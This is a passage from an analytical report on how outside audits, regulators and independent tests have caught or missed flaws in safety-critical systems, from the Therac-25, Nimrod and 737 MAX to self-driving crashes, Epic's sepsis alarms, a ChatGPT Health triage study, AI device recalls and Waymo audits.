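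The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and zero meant that no check was necessary. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th increment and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to the overdose.

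AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification. The FDA did not review the software before sale because AECL could use the easier route for devices similar to one already on the market.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the clinic's independent consultant recommended a device to check the turntable's position without relying on the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same thing in November. The regulator also asked for certain malfunctions to shut down the treatment completely, because operators could resume after most error messages by pressing one key. AECL did not install the device and only reduced the number of times an operator could resume from five to three. Four more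 patients received overdoses after the consultant's report. The device might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable had moved correctly, but it would probably have prevented the last accident in Yakima.

AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It then told hospitals that its new switch design had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a figure that no independent person had checked. When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns that winter, the hospital's physicist relied partly on this figure to rule out an overdose, which delayed the discovery of the real fault.

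The hospital's own physicist, Fritz Hager, found the Tyler fault by practising the correction with the operator until they could produce the error at will. AECL's engineers had tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident without reproducing it. A physicist in Chicago later found the same fault in the Therac-20, where students' typing errors had been blowing fuses for years. The older machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so its good record was little evidence of how safe the code would be without them.

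The FDA became much more demanding after the Tyler accidents. It sent AECL's repair plan back several times, and one reviewer noticed that AECL's test data seemed to prove that a correction did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form wrongly. At a meeting in 1987, users complained that nobody independent had evaluated the software. AECL's quality manager said two outside experts had reviewed it but could not name them. The company eventually hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant could not establish high confidence in two of its functions, so AECL added protection for both that did not depend on the computer. This was a good use of an audit because the consultant admitted the inspection's limits and the company changed the design.

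Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about AECL's development and quality control is incomplete. The technical faults behind the Tyler and Yakima overdoses are well established, but the causes of the other overdoses are not.

### Nimrod XV230: a safety case that the adviser had not read

On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a very hot duct. For decades, the design had allowed fuel to come close to the duct.

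Unlike the Therac-25, the Nimrod had both a safety case and an independent adviser. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and the defence technology company QinetiQ advised on it. *The Nimrod Review* called the safety case the best opportunity to find the design flaws before they killed anyone, but judged it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

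When BAE Systems presented the Nimrod safety case as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They did not reconsider even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

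QinetiQ was a separate company and could have asked for the reports, so lack of access does not explain its failure. The ministry could have discovered the problem with little effort by asking QinetiQ for written comments on a few individual hazards.

In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. They included creating an independent military airworthiness authority and replacing bulky safety cases with "Risk Cases", which, as Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains, should be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". A team that writes its own case is more likely to know what is in it, though it may also repeat its own assumptions.

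### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, raises a more fundamental objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will naturally collect evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook the rest. A reviewer who follows the engineers' argument step by step may then overlook the same things. Leveson would rather have engineers start by assuming the system is dangerous and look for ways it could hurt someone. She also points out that there is little evidence on how well safety cases work in practice.

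This criticism applies well to the Nimrod safety case, because the people who wrote and checked it believed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Defenders of safety cases accept that the bias is a danger but think a good safety case can counteract it. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, want developers to search vigorously for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and to record each one and how they dealt with it, so that a reviewer can see which doubts they considered. A defeater for the Nimrod might have been that, in 30 years of flying, few aircraft had been exposed to the exact combination of leaking fuel and a hot duct. Defenders can also say that a written argument at least makes its assumptions explicit, so an assessor can challenge them.

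The Therac-25 case partly supports the defenders of safety cases, because it suggests that any method can fail if the people using it have already decided where the danger lies. AECL's 1983 analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a harmful event and works back to its possible causes, and not a safety case. Fault trees are close to what Leveson recommends, but AECL left the software out of its analysis because it believed that testing had dealt with it.

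But a list of defeaters can also become a formality if a developer fills it with doubts that are easy to answer and leaves out the one that would delay the product. This is another reason for assessors to write their own list first. Neither side can cite a controlled comparison on systems like these, though researchers could run one by planting the same flaws in a safety case and in a hazard analysis.

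### Boeing 737 MAX: what the regulator did not know

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and push it down again after the pilots had raised it.

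MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control, activated more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. It activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019 before that aircraft crashed, killing 157. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

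The FAA delegated part of its checking to some of Boeing's own employees, known as authorised representatives, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. According to World of Aviation, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what these representatives knew. It drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no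 obligation to share the documents that recorded the test.

In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training. If the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator for the MAX, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each of the 200 aircraft it had ordered.

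Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, but the company did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash.

Some of Boeing's checkers saw the weakness. One representative asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the FAA never heard about them. The checkers had enough knowledge and access but too little power, and Boeing could overrule them without the FAA finding out. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding representatives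 reported perceiving "undue pressure".

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and some of its language is harsh, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were adequately independent. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so an audit that checked only compliance could have approved the certification. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests even during recertification, after both crashes.

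Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate important flight controls without a command from the crew, and how that system could fail. It still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but the FAA must approve each of these representatives, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.

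An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against representatives, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs. The inspector general's page still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for changes to existing models, under which the FAA approved the MAX as a version of a 1967 aircraft.

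In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The accident raised serious doubts about how Boeing controlled its factories and how the FAA supervised them, but it is weak evidence about whether the FAA now gets better information on software. In September 2025, the FAA resumed letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual new MAX aircraft, a task the agency had taken over in 2019.

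### Uber in Tempe: a test car with no outside check

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street at night. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at 45 miles per hour, and a car braking firmly from that speed can stop in about 30 metres.

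The system never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's documents that it first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. After each change, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross in front of the car. The design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the car identified a bicycle moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to avoid it.

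The learned component made the classification errors, but conventional design decisions made them much more dangerous. To reduce false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait a second before braking hard. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17.

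Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had not done enough to counter the well-known tendency of people supervising automation to stop paying attention. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash, and that the test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff.

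No outside assessor had to approve any of this. Federal guidance on automated vehicles was voluntary, and the NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. An assessor could have found some of the worst weaknesses without understanding the neural network. They could have started by asking what the car would do if someone crossed away from a crosswalk, and what would happen if the operator looked away.

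After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again. It told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber itself made this claim, and engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can easily correct for that crash, so the improvement might not extend to other situations.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged this and other recommendations in its reply. NHTSA did not introduce the requirement, and in 2021 it began to require crash reports instead.

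### Cruise in San Francisco: what the company told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres at around seven miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

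Cruise had permits from two California agencies, and both agencies depended heavily on what the company told them. The day after the crash, Cruise's staff met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

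Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, published in January 2024, found that Cruise had tried to show the full video at several meetings, but that poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. Staff did not describe the dragging and expected officials to see it in the video. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that afternoon's meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them.

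That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to NHTSA to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report had left out the dragging. The law firm's report was critical, and the company published it, but it was mildest on the question that mattered most to the clients paying for it. Prosecutors, using their legal powers, obtained an admission that the firm had not.

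The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had moved because its software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. If it had correctly registered a frontal impact, it would have stayed where it was. One camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the system did not classify or track her. The car finally stopped because its wheels were not turning normally, which it treated as a mechanical fault. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

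Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. An assessor who tested the manoeuvre only with nobody under the car would probably have approved it. The hazard analysis needed to cover how the car would confirm that nobody was underneath.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would stay still after such a crash. In 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and stricter reporting requirements, and GM stopped funding the taxi service that December. The most useful lesson for other regulators is that if the law had required the car to send its recording directly to the DMV, the quality of an internet connection and the candour of Cruise's staff would have mattered much less.

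### The five cases compared

| Case | Type of technology | Outside check before the accident | Main weakness in the checking | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Conventional software | Review for similarity to existing machines, with no software review | The maker rejected or delayed outsiders' advice | Protection that works without the computer |
| Nimrod XV230 | Aircraft design, no software involved | Independent adviser on the safety case | The adviser did not read the reports | New military airworthiness authority |
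| Boeing 737 MAX | Conventional software | FAA certification, partly by Boeing's staff | Warnings did not reach the FAA | Disclosure duties and protection for delegated staff |
| Uber, Tempe | Learned components and conventional software | None required | Nobody challenged the test plan | Volvo's emergency braking restored |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Learned components and conventional software | State permits | Regulators relied on the company's account | Recall, penalties and stricter reporting |

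A requirement for an independent assessor might have helped most in Tempe, where no one asked even basic questions. The Nimrod already had an independent assessor. At AECL and Boeing, people had raised concerns about relevant weaknesses before some or all of the deaths, but the companies could ignore them. An assessor whose concerns a company can ignore needs to be able to report directly to a regulator who can stop the product, which is a separate need from more skill or better access.

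### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know which flaw caused the accident, so they can search hundreds of thousands of pages for anyone who mentioned it. In 2015, the Boeing representative's question about a single sensor, which looks decisive now, was one of many concerns in a very large project, and many of the others probably turned out to be harmless. To judge an assessor fairly, investigators would need to consider all the warnings that looked equally serious at the time.

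The cases also come from a biased sample, because an audit that prevents an accident does not lead to an accident report. Suppose assessors examine 100 flawed systems and catch the flaws in 60, and the other 40 each cause a fatal accident. Investigators will study 40 accidents and find a failed audit behind every one. Someone who read only their reports might conclude that audits never work, although these audits prevented 60% of the accidents. For the same reason, Therac-25 and Tempe cannot show how much more dangerous systems are without an outside review, because measuring that would require also counting the unreviewed systems that never hurt anyone.

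The five cases are strong evidence that particular kinds of checking can fail, and they show how, but not how often. The evidence about organisations probably applies to AI, since a company can withhold a test result whatever technology it uses. The evidence about learned components is more limited, because it comes from two crashes involving two companies that no longer run self-driving cars.

Investigators can sometimes act before anyone dies, as they did in the federal inquiries into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Regulators could reduce the bias further by collecting records of the serious flaws that assessors find before release and what the developer did about each one. The FDA's files on the Therac-25 contain a small example. While the agency could still withhold approval, its reviewer noticed the test results that seemed to show that a correction had failed.

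## Outside tests and recalls of medical AI

In external validation, researchers test a model on data that its developer did not choose or hold, and compare its output with the condition each patient turned out to have. Accident investigators study cases that went wrong, but hospital records also cover patients for whom everything went right, so researchers can count an alarm's successes as well as its failures.

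### Measuring an alarm

The counts below are of hospital stays in a 2021 test of a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic medical records.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounded | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Alarm stayed silent | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm went off in 843 of the 2,552 real cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It also went off in 17% of the stays without sepsis. A nurse who hears the alarm needs to know how often it is right, which was only 12% of the time. When the alarm stayed silent, the patient was free of sepsis 95% of the time, but 93% of all stays were free of sepsis, so a nurse could learn very little from the silence.

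Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the illness is rare. This alarm was right for about 80% of stays, but an alarm that never sounded would have been right for 93%.

All these figures depend on the threshold, the score at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A model with a good AUC can still sound the alarm far too often for a busy ward. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI for sepsis, explains that hospitals also need the sensitivity and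 the share of correct alarms at the threshold they will use.

### The Michigan test of Epic's alarm

According to Fierce Healthcare, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the alarm when a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation. The team, which included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, studied nearly 27,700 adults who stayed in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the team counted a score of 6 or higher as an alarm. The hospitals had adopted this threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested.

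Epic's documents gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team measured 0.63. The study included enough patients that chance could explain a difference of only about 0.01.

The alarm sounded in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the missed patients still got antibiotics in time, so staff often noticed sepsis without the alarm. An alarm is most useful for patients whom staff would otherwise treat late. This one flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics and missed about 680 others who were also treated late. It caught roughly a fifth of the late-treated patients, and sounded in 38 stays for each one it caught.

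The workload also depends on how staff respond to alarms. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says that staff who checked each patient only at the first alarm would examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation puts the figure at 15 for the same policy. If staff responded to every alarm and looked for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one.

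Singh attributed much of the gap between the two AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its own analysis wrong. An auditor who repeated Epic's test with Epic's definitions might well have confirmed its figures, but hospitals would still not have known how well the alarm could warn them of sepsis that clinicians had not already recognized.

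A second Michigan study examined this problem more directly. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. An alarm after that order adds little, because the clinician already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan (2024) concluded that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. Jenna Wiens, who helped lead the study, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions.

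### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 analysis had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also told Fierce Healthcare that the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and the accuracy measurements. The company told TechTarget that the alarm would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

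The point about the threshold is weak, because a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a real benefit, though hospitals have to weigh them against alarms during nearly 7,000 stays. Epic's point about tuning is better, because a model adjusted to local patients might have ranked them more accurately.

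Epic could also fairly say that one university's hospitals are not typical. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of the first model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital at the top of that range might have been satisfied with the alarm, but no hospital could tell from Epic's figures where in the range it would fall.

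### A revised model that held up

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version was a regression with fixed weights, while the second combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own records. Epic also adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis for training. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic began work on the new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan test appeared, though the criticism may still have influenced the design.

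*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test of the new version of Epic's sepsis model. It uses data collected while the model was running, from about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems. Epic had told the researchers that its own tests at three sites gave AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86.

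| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of alarms that were right | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the outside results matched or exceeded the developer's at three sites and fell just short at the fourth. The old model, which the hospitals kept running in the background, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. The new model did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90. Wong and colleagues found no large differences in performance by age, sex, race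 or ethnicity beyond those that followed the underlying rate of sepsis.

Hospitals still need to set their own alarm thresholds because the same score means different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Most alarms were false at every hospital. Staff would have to check between 21 and 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

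The last column of the table also matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, for whom the model is unreliable. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of the total. A hospital manager could easily miss this when reading the headline results.

The AUCs may also be slightly too high. Under the study's definition, a patient had sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Because the alarms were live, they could prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient would then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis had not become more common after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

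All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study cannot show how it performs without tuning. The study also did not measure whether the alarm saved lives. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that a developer's accuracy figures can hold up when outsiders check them.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

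### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The company says it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but people can ask it whether to go to hospital, and they could die if its advice is wrong.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a test of the chatbot in Nature Medicine on 23 February, less than seven weeks after its launch. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), doctors wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether somebody played down the symptoms. They compared the chatbot's 960 answers with the physicians'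 judgements.

The main finding was that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did in 51.6% of emergencies. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it handled stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly. It never sent a patient without an emergency to the emergency room, but it told 64% of patients who only needed rest at home to do more, such as make a doctor's appointment. It showed a crisis-line banner in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Mount Sinai adds that the banner appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a patient described a specific plan for self-harm.

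OpenAI called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the chatbot is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the released data and found that the 51.6% came from only four of the 60 cases, the only ones with "emergency department now" as the single correct answer. Two were versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each had 16 variants, which produced 64 answers in total, and 33 of those were not urgent enough. The rate excluded the strokes and allergic reactions that the chatbot handled well. A tester also learns little about other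 emergencies from 16 variants of one case.

Most of the 33 errors were in answers about asthma. ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 asthma answers and five of 32 ketoacidosis answers.

The format also had a large effect. The original prompts made the chatbot choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of each case to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tried different ways of asking:

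| How the models had to answer | Emergency answers scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one of four letters | 17% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style, one letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as an error advised seeing a doctor within a day or two, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not test. The scorers had to assign this plan a single letter, and often chose the one for "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 free-text answers considered 20 safe.

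This supports part of OpenAI's objection, but it does not clear ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in their region. On the basic version of the asthma case with test results, all six other models chose the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health had answered "within 24–48 hours" to the same prompt, so the format cannot easily explain the difference. But the reviewing doctor did not agree that the asthma cases required the emergency department, so the correct answer is open to dispute.

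The Mount Sinai test is therefore good evidence that the chatbot gave inconsistent advice about asthma and suicide risk in early 2026, but weak evidence that it would miss half of all emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have acknowledged a similar problem in their own work. They had argued that natural conversation "rescues" the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after their larger experiment suggested the opposite. They now want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive answers scripted in advance. OpenAI's reply would be more persuasive with results from such a test, run by someone outside OpenAI.

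### Getting the results sooner

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the first independent test appeared in 2021. The second version had been available for more than three years before a large outside test covered several health systems. During both periods, patients were exposed to the models' mistakes. The ChatGPT Health test came much faster because the researchers wrote their own cases instead of waiting for patients to fall ill, but this meant the test could not measure patient outcomes.

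A hospital can get some of this evidence before it relies on a new model by running it silently. The software scores real patients without showing staff the results, and researchers later check which patients became ill. Hiding the scores also keeps alarms from influencing the diagnoses used to judge them. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic models this way, but the hospitals already depended on alarms for patient care. Silent running therefore suits a hospital's first alarm better than a replacement. It also doesn't test whether nurses will respond to the alarm or start ignoring it, so a hospital would still need to watch what happens when the alarm goes live.

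Test results can also go out of date as a hospital's patients change and developers retrain or replace their models. Hospitals could repeat a test fairly cheaply by keeping the cases and the scoring method, as long as the developer never trains on those cases.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Researchers have also looked for a link between the evidence that manufacturers had before sale and later problems with their devices. Most AI devices reach the American market by the FDA's easier route, which does not require a clinical trial. Of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, only six had public summaries that reported data from a randomised trial, and only three had summaries that reported patient outcomes.

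*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. The researchers counted each affected device separately, so one fault in five related products could count as five events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events, and delayed or lost functions for another 44.

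About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, of which makers recalled 43, half of them within about 15 months. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no link.

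Even the stronger result would not prove that validation prevents recalls. Suppose a market has 500 scanners with AI built in and 500 programs that only analyse images. Makers recall 15% of the scanners and 2% of the programs, because scanners have more parts that can break, and validation makes no difference to either rate. If 400 of the scanners and 150 of the programs have no reported validation, then about 11% of the products without reported validation would be recalled, compared with about 5% of those with it, only because more of the first group are scanners.

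| | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reported validation | 550 | 63 | 11.5% |
| Reported validation | 450 | 22 | 4.9% |

In an invented example, the odds of a recall are about 2.5 times as high for devices without validation, even though validation has no effect on recalls. Real recall data have the same problem. Recalls of AI-enabled devices have included a probe handle that could crack and grease that left marks on head scans, and a clinical test of the algorithm would not necessarily have caught either fault. Adjusting for medical specialty would not remove the problem, because radiology uses both scanners and software.

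Recalls also depend on whether anyone notices and reports a fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. These companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units, so more users can find faults, and because they have more staff to handle complaints. A little-used device could miss tumours without anyone noticing, never be recalled, and so count as a success in this kind of study.

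Finally, the researchers could see only the validation reported in public documents. Some makers may have tested their devices without reporting it. Others may have reported a test on old records that was too small or too easy to reveal much.

The association is still a reasonable warning to a hospital choosing between two similar products. To find out whether validation itself reduces harm, researchers would need a change in validation that did not depend on the makers' choices. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. If the agency introduced this for some device types a few years before others, researchers could compare changes in diagnostic errors between the groups instead of relying on recalls alone.

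## Audited and approved vehicles on the road

Hospital records were enough to test Epic's sepsis alarm, but a driving system's most important results come from the road. Two recent cases have both an outside assessment and a public record of the vehicles in use. In the United States, a testing company audited how the driverless taxi company Waymo manages safety. In the Netherlands, a public authority examined and approved Tesla's driver-assistance system.

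### What the auditors examined at Waymo

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, the German testing company, had completed two audits over several months.

One audit covered Waymo's safety case programme, the procedures its staff use to write safety claims, choose evidence for them and manage the whole argument. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check that employees applied the policies consistently. They found that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases, and followed a best-practice guide from the industry consortium AVSC.

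The other audit covered remote assistance, in which a car's software sends a request for information to a person in an office when it cannot interpret the car's surroundings with confidence. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days on site, and found that Waymo followed the consortium's guide for this work too.

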